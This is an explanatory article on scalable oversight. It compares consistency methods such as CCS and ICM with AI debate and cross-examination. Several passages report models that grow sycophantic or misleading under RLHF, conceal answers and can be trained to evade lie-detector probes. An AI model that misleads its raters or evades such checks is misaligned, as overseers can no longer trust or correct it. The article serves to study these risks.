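# Judge-free consistency methods compared with AI debate and cross-examination

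## What problem do consistency methods and debate both try to solve?

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems on work that the supervisor cannot reliably check. The usual ways of training a language model require someone who can tell which of its answers are correct. On hard enough questions, nobody can, or it is too expensive to do so. Two families of methods try to get true answers anyway. Judge-free consistency methods look for the set of answers that fit together best, without anyone judging which are right. In debate, two AI systems argue before a judge who is less able than they are. Cross-examination, a refinement of debate, lets each side question the other to expose contradictions.

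*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples of how hard it can be for a person to judge an AI's work. One is a person trying to grade a move by AlphaGo, which plays Go better than any human. The other is a lawyer who would need a very long time to confirm that an AI-written contract of several thousand pages does what the client wanted. This is mainly a problem when a person's opinion is the only available check. If a program can verify the result, as with code that has a complete set of tests, developers can train on the outcome of that check instead.

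Suppose a supervisor has 1,000 proposed solutions to maths problems, four for each of 250 problems, and a language model has to mark each one right or wrong. The solutions are in ordinary prose, so proof-checking software can't verify them, and the supervisor has the time and skill to check perhaps twenty. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) study a school-level task of this form in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. In one of their solutions, a man who gave away 40 pencils and kept 10 must have had 50, so each of his ten boxes held 5. Anyone can check that, but the supervisor runs into trouble when the problems are much harder and the wrong solutions read just as smoothly.

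### Why approval stops tracking truth

Developers commonly train assistants by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People choose which of a model's answers they prefer, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict those preferences, and further training pushes the first model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. This process rewards approval, which is a decent stand-in for correctness as long as raters can tell right from wrong. But *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) argues that a model that learns by imitating people may reproduce their mistakes, and one that learns to please raters may output errors the raters can't detect. The paper adds that scaling up models alone is unlikely to help, because the fault lies in the training objective rather than the model's abilities.

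Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, make the point exact. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's false belief, but their first theorem covers any behaviour that one can score. Let *r* be the reward an answer earns and *β* the strength of the training pressure, and let *g* equal 1 when an answer has some bad property and 0 when it doesn't. For an idealised version of RLHF, the change in how often the bad property turns up is

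$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{after}}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{before}}[g]=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}\left(g,\,e^{\beta r}\right)}{\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta r}\right]}$$

where the right-hand side runs over the answers the model gave before this training. Now let the model write maths solutions, and let *g* mark the wrong ones. If raters catch errors, wrong solutions earn less, the covariance is negative and training makes errors rarer. If approval has nothing to do with correctness, the covariance is zero, and training leaves the error rate where it was no matter how hard it pushes. And if wrong solutions read slightly better than right ones, perhaps because they skip the awkward steps, training produces more of them.

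There is some evidence of this from practice. An April 2025 update made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic, and OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* lists a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks among the changes that may have contributed. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect evaluator rating to more than 80%. On the study's marketplace benchmark, it also made all four kinds of misleading language the study tracked more common, including unverified claims and paltering (saying true things to mislead).

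The best-known experiment provides weaker evidence than its reputation suggests. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people a few minutes per item to judge a model's answers before and after RLHF. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points across three set-ups while correctness barely changed, and people accepted wrong answers more often, by 24 points on questions about long stories and 18 on programming. Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll later examined the code. Their critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reports that the training pipeline had cut the stories so short that in 86–88% of examples the model could not have worked out the answer, and that the reward model was never given the story at all. They fixed this and re-ran one set-up with a newer model, and training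 raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human study, and they accept that optimising for human feedback creates incentives to mislead.

The most useful run in the critique is probably a side experiment that kept the newer model but restored the cuts to the text. The model learned to do little better than guess, although its accuracy did not fall as it had in the original. This is roughly the zero-covariance case, except that the model also lacked the text it needed. So there is little evidence in this experiment that RLHF actively teaches deception, but the critique does not refute the less dramatic failure, in which a model learns nothing about truth from an uninformed judge's approval.

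### What a model holds and does not report

Both families of methods assume that the model knows something about the right answer that its ordinary output doesn't reliably convey. If the model knew as little as its supervisor, neither could do much to solve the problem.

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested this on three open models with about 1,700 factual questions. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question, then compared two ways of ranking the right answers above the wrong ones. One used the probabilities the model assigns to its words. The other used a probe, a small classifier they had trained on the model's internal activations for separate questions with known answers. The probe ranked answers better in all three models, by a relative 40% on average, though the figure was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked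 the true answer first even though the model never produced it in 1,000 tries.

Models can also withhold an answer when instructed to. In *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, Dingeto (2026) told eight models to give answers that contradicted what they knew, then recovered the concealed choice from their activations with a balanced accuracy of 0.70 to 0.87, compared with 0.25 for guessing. However, a model can be trained specifically to evade this method.

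It is open to dispute how much of this knowledge is really hidden. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports that a probe on a 7-billion-parameter model separated hazardous from harmless clinical cases almost perfectly (98.2% on AUROC, a ranking score on which guessing gets 50%), while the model's written answers flagged only 45.1% of the hazards. The paper interprets the difference as a 53-point gap between what the model knows and what it does. But a ranking score and a detection rate measure different things, and a model can rank cases well yet flag few of them because its threshold for flagging is too high. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found this kind of fault in a logic task. Output probabilities already ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones, and a single correction to a small model's bias between "yes" and "no" raised its accuracy from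 50% to 81% without access to its internals.

*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a model's own activations predict whether it will answer a question correctly, compared with another model's activations. On factual questions where the two models' results differed, the model's own activations gave an advantage of about 5%. On maths questions they gave none. The maths result shows only that a model's activations held no signal about its own success that the other model's activations lacked, so models may still have mathematical knowledge. Still, it would be unwise to assume that a model already knows which of the 1,000 solutions are correct and that we only need to extract that knowledge.

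### Drop the judge, or help the judge

One response is to use judge-free methods, which don't ask a supervisor for verdicts. True answers must be consistent with one another. For example, a statement and its negation can't both be true, and two solutions to the same problem that end in different numbers can't both be right. A judge-free method searches for answers that satisfy such constraints and are coherent according to the model. Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) does this in the model's activations, and Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) does it over a whole set of labels. Because the supervisor supplies no answers, the supervisor's mistakes can't carry over into the results. These methods rely on the search finding, among all the coherent ways to mark 1,000 solutions, the one that tracks mathematical correctness.

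The other response keeps the weak judge and changes what the judge gets to see. Shah and colleagues describe this as a series of steps. People who can't demonstrate a good answer may still be able to rate one. If they can't rate it unaided, an AI critique may help, and if they can't tell whether the critique is sound, a second AI can criticise the critique. Continuing this process leads to debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. For the contract of several thousand pages, an opposing system needs only to point to a few bad lines, which the lawyer can read. This approach assumes that judging a flaw somebody has pointed out is much easier than finding it, and that a false answer leaves flaws an opponent can find.

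Both remain research techniques. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a frontier lab using scalable oversight protocols in production.

### Consultancy, and two things called "debate"

Experimenters need a comparison without an opponent to test whether the opponent in a debate helps. They usually use consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced in 2023. In consultancy, a single AI system argues for one answer, and the judge may question it before deciding. This resembles ordinary RLHF in the important respect that one system makes its case to a person and benefits from persuading them.

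A consultant gives judges only weak help. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked judges questions about stories they could not read. Human judges got 60% right unaided and 78% with a consultant, while AI judges got 48% and 54%. AI judges became less accurate when the experimenters selected for more persuasive consultants. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), a consultant made no real difference, and accuracy was 51.25% before and 48.75% after. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) traces many of the errors in Michael and colleagues' human consultancies to consultants who obscured the relevant evidence.

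Comparing debate with standard consultancy may overstate debate's advantage, because the experimenters assign the consultant its answer, and half the time they assign the wrong one. A real assistant would mostly argue for the answer it thought was right. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) therefore uses open consultancy, in which the system produces its own answer and defends it. A finding that debate beats consultancy is less informative without knowing which version was used.

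The word "debate" is also ambiguous. Elasky and colleagues distinguish debate before a judge from a technique, often given the same name, in which several models exchange answers over a few rounds and then take a majority vote. "Multi-agent discussion" is a better label for the second, because the models don't have to persuade a judge or oppose each other. If four models discuss one of the 250 problems and settle on an answer, the evidence for that answer is their agreement, so the technique is closer to the judge-free methods than to debate before a judge.

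### Scoring a method against answers it never sees

Nobody can measure a method's accuracy on questions whose answers are unknown. Researchers therefore choose tasks with known answers (the ground truth), hide those answers from the method and any judge, and use them only to score the results. The answers must be thoroughly hidden. Wen and colleagues found their own results suspiciously good, so they copied the data into a new file without the labels and reran the method. One of them also reproduced the findings separately with different code.

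The choice of score matters. Suppose 700 of the 1,000 solutions are right and 300 are wrong. A lazy marker who calls everything right judges 700 solutions correctly. A discerning marker who passes 500 of the right solutions and fails 200 of the wrong ones also judges 700 correctly.

| Measure | What it reports | Lazy marker | Discerning marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of marks that match the truth | 70% | 70% |
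| AUROC | Chance that a random right solution scores above a random wrong one, with ties counting half | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Macro-F1 | Plain average of two F1 scores, one for "right" and one for "wrong"; each F1 balances false alarms against misses | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| Matthews correlation coefficient | Correlation between marks and truth, from −1 to 1, with 0 for no relation | 0 | 0.36 |

Accuracy doesn't distinguish between the two markers, which is why Elasky and colleagues report macro-F1. Consultancy pushes judges towards agreeing with whatever the consultant proposes, and a judge who defaulted to one verdict could still score well on accuracy. AUROC has the further advantage of needing no cut-off between "right" and "wrong", so it suits methods that give each solution a graded score.

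Even after hiding the answers, experimenters still have to simulate a supervisor who knows or understands less than the AI. Khan and colleagues let the debaters read a story but show the judge only quotations and arguments. Elasky and colleagues show the judge everything but use a weaker model as the judge. In one of their pairings, the debater alone solves 62.5% of a set of abstract visual puzzles, while the judge alone solves 12.5%. Shah and colleagues see drawbacks in both approaches. A judge who lacks only the text can reason as well as ever, an advantage that a person facing a far more capable system could not count on. A weak model may follow arguments so badly that its verdicts are mostly noise.

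A few tasks come closer to the real situation. Wen and colleagues asked which of two blog posts a man had written, a question with a recorded answer because the bloggers had stated their gender. Five human annotators were right an estimated 60% of the time, while ICM reached 80% without any labels. The annotators were worse than the model at this task, and the truth did not depend on their opinion. But a supervisor facing 980 unchecked maths solutions has no recorded answers.

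## How can a method with no judge pick out true answers?

Logic alone does little to show which of the 1,000 maths solutions are correct. If the four solutions to a problem end in four different numbers, at most one can be right, so a consistent marker has five options, which are to pass one of the four or fail them all. Over 250 such problems, there are 5²⁵⁰ consistent ways to mark the set, or about 10¹⁷⁵, and only one of them is correct. A judge-free method needs some further way to choose. Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) uses the model's activations, and Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) uses its predictions.

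### CCS: a search through activations

CCS, which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, first turns each question into a contrast pair. For a maths solution, the pair might be "Is this solution correct? Yes" and "Is this solution correct? No". One of the two statements is true, but CCS has no label showing which. The model processes both, and CCS records the activations at the last word of each.

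The two sets of activations differ partly because one statement is true and the other false, and partly because one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". The second difference is irrelevant and would outweigh the first, so CCS removes it. It subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" statements from those of each "Yes" statement, then does the same for the "No" statements.

A toy example shows why this works. Suppose that, along one axis, ending in "Yes" adds 10 to the activation, being true adds 1, and being false subtracts 1. For "Are cats mammals?", "Yes" scores 11 and "No" scores −1. For "Is 22+59=237?", "Yes" scores 9 and "No" scores 1. The "Yes" average is 10 and the "No" average is 0. Subtracting each group's average from its scores leaves both true statements at +1 and both false ones at −1.

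Next comes a linear probe. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1, which CCS treats as the probability that the statement is true. Call this number *p*⁺ for the "Yes" statement and *p*⁻ for the "No" statement. Training adjusts the weights to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all the pairs:

$$L=\left[p^{+}-(1-p^{-})\right]^2+\min(p^{+},p^{-})^2$$

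The first term, consistency, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that outputs 0.5 for everything would also make this term zero, so the loss includes a second term, confidence, which is small only when at least one of the two probabilities is close to zero.

| *p*⁺ | *p*⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
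| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

To answer a question, CCS averages *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻, so the first row gives a 0.85 probability of "yes". Burns and colleagues train the probe ten times from random starting weights and keep the run with the lowest loss, and the method doesn't need correct answers at any step.

### Which side is "true"?

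The second and third rows of the table have the same loss, although they give opposite answers. Swapping *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ across the whole dataset doesn't change the loss either. So CCS can sort the 1,000 solutions into two piles, but it can't identify which pile holds the correct ones.

In practice, researchers decide which pile is true using the correct answers, which they were supposed to withhold. Burns and colleagues score both ways of naming the piles against the test labels and report the higher accuracy. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, choose the direction with the better AUROC. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting models' fabrications, uses its training labels to decide whether to flip the score.

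This supervision amounts to a single bit for a whole dataset, and I don't think it should worry anyone who wants to use CCS. If a probe sorts 70% of solutions correctly and the supervisor's twenty checked solutions are a random sample, they would give the correct bit about 97% of the time (with ties broken by a coin toss).

The better-of-two rule affects how we read published accuracies, because under it no probe can score below 50%, and guessing on 100 questions averages about 54%. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, a follow-up that reran CCS on two models, also scored linear probes with random, untrained weights. These probes did very well. CCS beat them, but not by a huge margin, so a random probe is a much fairer baseline than a coin flip.

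In principle, the piles can also be named without labels. Burns and colleagues suggest joining two statements from opposite piles with "and". Since one of the two is false, the joint statement must be false, so the pile it lands in is the "false" pile. This requires the model to represent the truth of compound statements as well as simple ones. For their own evaluations, Burns and colleagues used the labels, which was simpler.

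Labels can also enter through less visible choices. CCS accuracy depends heavily on which layer of the network supplies the activations. When Wen and colleagues compared CCS with their own method, they reported its best result across all layers and both directions, which favors CCS. Burns and colleagues also balanced their datasets so that each of the two answers was correct equally often, which requires knowing the answers. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* argues that CCS may therefore not be truly unsupervised, and shows that unbalanced data can hurt its performance. In the toy example, if "yes" were the right answer to every question, every "Yes" statement would score 11, the average would be 11, and subtracting it would remove the truth signal along with the effect of the word "Yes".

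The real effect is more complicated than the toy example suggests. When Canavan and colleagues trained CCS only on correct maths solutions, it got significantly worse, as expected. When they trained it only on incorrect ones, it did about as well as when trained on a balanced set, or better, which surprised them.

### What the 2022 results showed, and what explains them

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten datasets, covering tasks such as sentiment, topic classification and common-sense reasoning. Its average accuracy was 71.2%, compared with 83.7% for a probe trained on the correct labels. Zero-shot prompting (asking the model with no worked examples) reached 67.2% after a correction for bias towards one answer. These averages leave out T0, whose developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. The four-point gain over prompting is modest, and the models are old and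 small by today's standards, but the result showed that unlabelled activations were enough to classify statements well above chance.

Burns and colleagues also tested misleading prompts by putting a string of absurd questions and answers before each question, such as a claim that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. In UnifiedQA, the only model this affected much, zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. A prefix of correct answers had similar effects, so the absurd prompt may simply have confused the model's output rather than made it lie.

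CCS searches for something that obeys the rules of logic, as truth does, but most of the later evidence points to a different explanation for why it works. Burns and colleagues themselves tried a simpler method with no logical rule in the loss. It takes the difference between the two activations in each pair and finds the direction along which those differences vary most. It averaged 70.1%, about one point below CCS.

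Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, then removed each term of the loss in turn, using Llama-2-7b. On a set of Amazon reviews, the full method scored 93%, the confidence term alone 94%, and the consistency term alone 67%. On film reviews the three figures were 87%, 81% and 60%. So the consistency term, which expresses the logical rule, contributes less. The confidence term was supposed only to stop the probe from answering 0.5 to everything, but they found that it also pulls the probe towards directions in which the activations vary a lot, because a probe can only give confident answers along a direction where the data is spread out.

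*What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* reports that the trained probe's loss on new data is sometimes higher than 0.2, the loss a probe would get by answering 0.4 to everything. The probe often rates both "Yes" and "No" as true, or both as false, yet it still classifies well because it tends to be more confident about the right one. The follow-up also found that there isn't one special direction. When it forced each new probe to be at right angles to all the earlier ones, accuracy fell only slightly over twenty rounds. For UnifiedQA, accuracy went from 92% to 91% after the first direction was excluded. I think CCS finds a region of the activations that carries plenty of information about truth, but calling the particular direction it settles on the model's belief would be a stretch.

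Results also vary widely by task. In Schouten and Bloem's experiments, CCS was essentially perfect at judging comparisons between numbers and checking which country a city is in. On two harder datasets, one about cause and effect and one about whether one sentence follows from another, it was little better than chance.

### ICM: labels that predict one another

ICM works with labels rather than activations. It looks for a full set of "True" and "False" labels in which the model can predict each label from all the others. Wen and colleagues call this mutual predictability. The idea is related to peer prediction, which scores people's reports by how well they predict other people's reports.

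For a set *D* of examples *xᵢ* with labels *yᵢ*, ICM tries to maximise

$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_i \log P\left(y_i \mid x_i,\ \text{all the other labelled examples}\right)-I(D)$$

where *P* is the probability the model gives to a label after reading the other labelled examples in its prompt, *I(D)* counts the pairs of labels that break a logical rule, and *α* sets the balance between the two. The researchers write the rules by hand, and they are simple. For maths it is the rule about conflicting answers, and for comparisons it is that if A is better than B then B isn't better than A.

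*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) relates this objective to the more familiar joint probability of the labels, the natural measure of how well they fit together. The joint probability is the product of the first label's probability, the second's given the first, the third's given the first two, and so on. ICM instead conditions each label on all the others. Statisticians use the same shortcut, called pseudo-likelihood, when the joint probability takes too much computation. The two measures are close when the model has already seen so many examples that a few more hardly change its predictions.

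Wen and colleagues illustrate the objective with four statements:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

The logical rule requires exactly one of the first two to be true, and exactly one of the last two. That leaves four of the sixteen possible labellings. The table shows scores for three of these and for one labelling that breaks the rule. The probabilities are invented for illustration, and *α* is 50, the value Wen and colleagues start from.

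| Labels for 1–4 | Contradictory pairs | Probability of each label given the other three | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | 0 | 0.90 | −21 |
| True, False, True, False | 0 | 0.60 | −102 |
| False, True, True, False | 0 | 0.20 | −322 |
| True, True, True, True | 2 | 0.95 | −14 |

The third labelling does badly because it mixes two ideas of what "harmless" means, so no label helps to predict the others. The second reverses every label in the first, so it is just as consistent, and CCS could not choose between them. ICM can, because its prompt includes the words "more harmless" and "True", which lead the model to give the first labelling a higher probability. This is an advantage over CCS, because ICM needs no labelled examples to identify which group of answers is "True".

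The last row shows a weakness. If every label is "True", each one is very easy to predict, and with *α* at 50 the penalty for contradictions is too small to matter (4 points here, because the formula counts each pair in both orders). Wen and colleagues found that maximising the score left many contradictions in place, so their search repairs them directly.

Trying every labelling is impossible for a realistic dataset, so ICM builds one up gradually:

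1. Label eight examples at random and repair any contradictions among them.
2. Pick another example. It can be one that already has a label, so early mistakes can be undone, and examples with a logical link to labelled ones are much more likely to come up.
3. Give it the label the model finds most probable in light of all the current labels.
4. If this creates a contradiction, try each consistent way to label the clashing pair and keep the one with the best score.
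5. Compare the new score with the old. Keep the change if the score went up. If it went down by some amount *d*, keep the change anyway with probability *e*^(−*d*/*T*), where the "temperature" *T* starts at 10 and falls over time.

Step 5 comes from simulated annealing, a standard method for searches that might otherwise get stuck on a mediocre solution. A change that lowers the score by 5 points has a 61% chance of being accepted at the start and about a 1% chance after 2,000 steps. Starting from random labels seems to do little harm. When Wen and colleagues deliberately made all the initial labels wrong, accuracy dropped only moderately.

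### How ICM compares with human labels

After ICM labels a dataset, the researchers fine-tune the model on those labels and test it on new examples. They mainly compare it with a model fine-tuned on gold labels, the correct answers that come with the benchmark. Wen and colleagues used about 2,000 to 2,600 training examples for each of three tasks. In GSM8K-verification, the model judges whether a solution to a school maths problem is correct. TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions. In Alpaca, the model judges which of two responses is more helpful and harmless. The base models were Llama 3.1 8B for the maths task and Llama 3.1 70B for the other two.

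| Source of labels | GSM8K-verification | TruthfulQA | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS probe (no fine-tuning) | 67.0% | 63.0% | 53.0% |
| GPT-4o, majority of ten answers | 75.1% | 81.9% | 65.2% |
| ICM | 77.0% | 90.9% | 68.0% |
| Gold labels | 78.1% | 92.0% | – |
| Crowdsourced human labels | – | – | 65.5% |

ICM comes within about a point of gold labels on the first two tasks and beats labels from GPT-4o, a bigger model with extensive human-supervised training. On Alpaca, it beats human labels by 2.5 points. Helpfulness has no independent ground truth, so the test answers are majority votes of four people, while each training label came from one person. ICM predicted the majority's view better than a model trained on noisy individual labels. That is useful, but it isn't evidence that ICM can detect something people can't.

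Wen and colleagues took a set of correct labels and flipped some at random until the set was as accurate as ICM's. The model learned less from this set than from ICM's labels. The researchers suspect that ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding of the task, including where that understanding is wrong.

In the January 2026 revision of the paper, Wen and colleagues also report a test at production scale. They used a faster version of ICM to label 5,000 pairs of responses with Claude 4 Sonnet's base model, trained a reward model on those labels, and used it to train an assistant. On average, the assistant matched one trained from production-grade human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code. The scores came from another Anthropic reward model, so they measure agreement with that model's preferences. In a direct test of the two Sonnet reward models, the human-supervised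 one was better on average, and on two difficult test sets it reached 66% while most of the others were close to chance. ICM can only draw out knowledge the base model already has, and it seems the base model didn't have enough for those questions.

### Simpler methods do nearly as well

ICM has many parts, and it isn't obvious which matter. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues examined them one at a time in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (2026), using the same datasets. They measured each simple method by how much of the gap between zero-shot prompting and gold labels it closes. If zero-shot prompting gets 50% and gold labels get 70%, a method that gets 65% has closed three-quarters of the gap.

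The crudest method puts a few examples in the prompt with random labels. These labels carry no information about which answers are true, yet the method closed 53–93% of the gap, depending on the dataset. On Alpaca, a single example with a random label came within one point of using gold labels. A base model has not been trained as an assistant, and much of its poor zero-shot score seems to come from failing to recognize the task or the format. Examples fix that even when their labels are random. I think this makes "matches gold labels" a less impressive result on these benchmarks, because a large part of the gap has nothing to do with identifying true answers.

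On the maths task, random labels in the prompt plateaued at about 61%, compared with 68% for gold labels. To improve on this, Shrivastava and colleagues used bootstrapping, in which the model repeatedly labels examples for itself. It first labels some examples with no help, then uses eight of them in a prompt to label a fresh batch, and up to 128 of the new labels go into the final prompt. They also enforced consistency between rounds. For each maths problem, they marked the solution the model scored highest as correct, along with any others that gave the same number, and marked the rest as incorrect. Together, the two techniques closed 83–100% of the gap with prompting and 91–99% with fine-tuning.

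Wen and colleagues had concluded that mutual predictability was the most important part of ICM, while Shrivastava and colleagues credit bootstrapping and consistency. These views overlap, since bootstrapping chooses each new label in light of earlier ones, which tends to make the labels predict one another. They mostly disagree about whether ICM's elaborate search is worth the extra computation, and on current evidence I doubt it is. ICM has to re-read all its existing labels each time it considers a change, so labelling 1,000 solutions takes at least 500,000 passes through the model. Shrivastava and colleagues needed hours on four high-end GPUs to label 256 examples with ICM, whereas bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes. Canavan and colleagues, a team with several of the same members, used bootstrapping instead of ICM for this reason.

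The comparison is imperfect because Shrivastava and colleagues couldn't reproduce ICM's scores, so they used those from the original paper. When they ran the official code with settings the original team had confirmed, ICM's labels on Alpaca reached about 75% accuracy, then fell to about 46% before it had finished 256 examples. Other researchers told Shrivastava's team they had similar problems. Stopping at the peak would have helped, but identifying it requires the correct answers.

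They found two further problems that affect the original results:

- **The TruthfulQA score benefits from a leak.** The consistency rule for this dataset came from the gold labels: answers with the same gold label had to get the same mark, and answers with opposite gold labels had to get opposite marks. One question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host a national government, and London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg all share a gold label. A model that knows London is a capital can then mark all four correctly, even if it has no idea about Saint Petersburg.
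- **The prompts contained a stray space at the end,** which made Llama models expect a number and may have lowered the scores. On the task of guessing which blogger was a man, Shrivastava and colleagues got about 75% from the base model with no examples, compared with the roughly 65% in the original paper. They aren't sure that the space explains the difference. If 75% is right, most of ICM's lead over the human annotators on that task comes from simply asking the model.

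The leak doesn't affect the maths result, though the stray space may have lowered the scores there too. I would still trust that result most of the three, but it holds only for small training sets. With around 30,000 examples, training on gold labels gained about ten more points, while the simple unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing or collapsed to 50–55%. Unlike the model's own labels, more gold labels can teach it new things. Shrivastava and colleagues didn't test ICM at this size.

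### The assumption underneath

CCS, ICM and bootstrapping all rely on truth being the most salient feature of the data, meaning the property that the model represents most strongly and that best organises the examples. Logical rules can't single out truth, because other properties can satisfy them too. For example, the property "a typical teacher would accept this solution" flips between "Yes" and "No" just as truth does, can hold for only one of several conflicting answers, and may have labels that predict one another very well. A method that found this property would satisfy every constraint above while reproducing the teacher's mistakes.

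Each method depends on salience. CCS tends to pick directions with high variance, and ICM favours whatever pattern the model can most easily continue. The two may be more alike than they look, since Shrivastava and colleagues tried a version of ICM's idea as a probe on activations and it did about as well as CCS. ICM and bootstrapping have the advantage that they name the concept in the prompt, which steers the model towards it. This only helps with concepts the model already connects to those words. When Wen and colleagues secretly defined the better poem as the one that mentions the sun, ICM did no better than guessing.

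Burns and colleagues gave some grounds for optimism about truth in particular. CCS sometimes worked with only a single contrast pair, and a probe trained on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% on other tasks, as good as probes trained on each task separately. They also said that the model must be able to tell whether a statement is true and must actually be working that out as it reads.

The standard benchmarks make the assumption easy to satisfy. Canavan and colleagues point out that in the datasets used in earlier work, often no feature was more salient than truth, true and false examples were roughly balanced, and every question had a definite answer. They built datasets that broke each condition, and no method they tried was reliable on any of these datasets.

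## What does the judge do in debate, and what does cross-examination add?

Debate relies on a judge, whereas judge-free methods rely on what a model represents most strongly. The judge can't follow the whole argument, so the debate has to narrow a large dispute to one claim that the judge can check. Cross-examination stops the debaters from changing their story as the dispute narrows.

### The debate game

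Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, define the game as follows:

1. Two AI systems, here called Alice and Bob, receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information.
5. One debater's gain is the other's loss.

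The debaters learn by self-play, as AlphaZero learned Go. After training, developers can stop at step 2 and take the answer, because training has favoured answers that hold up in a debate. A reward model that predicts the judge's verdicts can decide most of the training games to save the judge's time.

Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The judge's confidence is a poor guide to when to stop, because the judge might have felt sure after each of these statements.

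The debaters follow a single line of argument rather than surveying all the pros and cons, and whoever abandons that line loses. If Alice had responded to Bali by switching to Hawaii, Bob should have won, because Bali was a good enough answer to Alaska. This rule makes sense when debaters always use their best available argument, because if Alice's best reply fails, her others would have failed too.

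Debate depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as something to test in each setting. In their own small experiment, the judge was an image classifier that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two competing systems chose the pixels. The debaters could choose which pixels to reveal but couldn't misreport them, and debate needs some evidence of this kind that nobody can fake.

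### How a large dispute becomes a small one

Irving and colleagues' clearest example is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She must split the range in half and give a count for each half, and Bob then picks the half whose count he thinks is wrong.

| Range in dispute | True count | Alice's count | Alice's split | Bob challenges |
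|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 6 | 7 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 2 | 3 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 1 | 2 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 0 | 1 | 15 is prime, 16 is not | 15 |

Alice's two counts have to add up to her total, so she can move the error from one half to the other but can't get rid of it. The judge checks the additions and, at the end, whether 15 is prime. A range of a billion numbers takes 30 rounds, and even all numbers up to 100 digits long take only about 330. The debaters do the hard part, since Bob needs the true counts to know which half is wrong.

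Complexity theory gives a measure of how much such a game could settle. It sorts questions into classes by the resources needed to answer them:

- P contains the questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. This is the usual rough definition of "feasible".
- NP contains the questions where a computer can check a "yes" in polynomial time if somebody supplies a solution. Checking a completed sudoku is easy, for example, though filling one in may be hard.
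- PSPACE contains the questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is who wins from a given Go position when there is a limit on the number of turns. A program can try every continuation while reusing the same memory, but it would take far too long to finish.

We can replace the judge with a polynomial-time program *H* that reads the question *q* and the debaters' statements. An output of 1 means Alice wins. In the formulas below, ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every".

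| Statements | Alice wins if | Formula | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | the judge can see unaided that she is right | *H*(*q*) | P |
| 1 | she can say something that passes the judge's check | ∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*) | NP |
| 2 | she can say something that passes whatever Bob replies | ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) | Σ₂P |
| Polynomially many | she always has a reply that keeps her winning | ∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, …) | PSPACE |

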